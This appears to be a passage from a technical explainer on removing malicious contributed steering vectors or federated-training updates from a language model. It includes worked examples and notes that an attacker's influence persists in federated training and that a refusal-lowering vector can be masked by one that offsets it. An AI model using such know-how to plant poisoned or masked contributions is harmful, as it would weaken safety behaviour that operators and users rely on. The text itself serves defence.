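Once an operator has identified a bad steering vector, removing it is simple if the operator kept the individual contributions. In a sum, the operator subtracts $\alpha_j v_j$. If $m$ is the average of K vectors, the average without contributor j is

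$$m_{-j} = \frac{Km - v_j}{K-1}.$$

Suppose an operator averages three people's bullet-point vectors, (3, 0), (3, 0) and (3, −2), and the third is bad. The average is about (3, −0.67). To remove the bad vector, the operator multiplies the average by 3 to get (9, −2), subtracts (3, −2) to get (6, 0), and divides by 2 to get (3, 0). This is exactly the average the operator would have had if the third person had never contributed.

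Pooled examples work the same way. If contributor j supplied $n_j$ of the N pairs, then

$$v_{-j} = \frac{Nv - n_j v_j}{N - n_j}.$$

The operator can recompute $v_j$ from that person's texts. For a LoReFT average, the same method works on the edits, as long as the operator kept each contributor's R, W and b and didn't reduce the combined edit to fewer directions. Medians, Krum and FoolsGold have no subtraction formula, because removing one contribution can change how the rule treats the others. For these, the operator reruns the rule on the remaining contributions, which is quick for steering vectors.

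Removing a contributed vector $v_j$ leaves no trace of it in the model's trained weights, because they never changed. Secure aggregation makes removal harder, because the operator never saw $v_j$ and may have to ask all the other contributors to resubmit their vectors.

Removing an update from federated training is much harder, because later updates depend on it. In each round, the shared model changes from $w_t$ to

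$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k p_k\,\Delta_k(w_t),$$

where $\Delta_k(w_t)$ is the update that client k computes from the current model. If an attacker changes the model in one round, every honest client responds to the changed model in the next.

Suppose a model consists of one number, starting at 0, and in each round the honest clients together move it halfway to 10. In the first round only, an attacker also subtracts 4.

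| After round | Without the attacker | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 7.75 |

Reversing the attacker's update after round 3 means adding 4, which gives 11.75 instead of 8.75. This overshoots because the honest clients had already corrected most of the damage. The operator could work out here that only 1 is missing, but there is no such simple calculation for a large neural network. The certain method is to go back to the round before the attack and retrain without the attacker. This could take a lot of computation, because training can run for thousands of rounds, and some clients or their data might no longer be available. Researchers in federated unlearning are looking for approximations that need less computation, but these may leave part of the attack's effect in place.

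Steering can lose the advantage of exact removal if the operator copies the federated process. In FedReFT, clients mix one another's interventions into their own and then train further, so deleting one client's file doesn't undo its influence on the rest. The same problem arises if contributors compute new vectors on a model while earlier ones are active. An operator who wants exact removal should compute each contribution on the original model and combine them only at the end.

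Removing a contribution can also expose a problem that it was offsetting. If one vector raises refusal by 1 and another lowers it by 1, their sum has no effect on refusal, and removing the first makes the model less safe. Gates that an operator trained together pose the same problem, because their settings depend on which vectors were present during training. The operator therefore has to test the remaining combination before using it.

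Even exact removal can't take back harmful answers that users have already received or repair anything people made from them, such as insecure code or new contrastive pairs. Downloaded copies of the vector will also keep working, and a site that withdrew it could warn the people who have copies only if it knew who they were.
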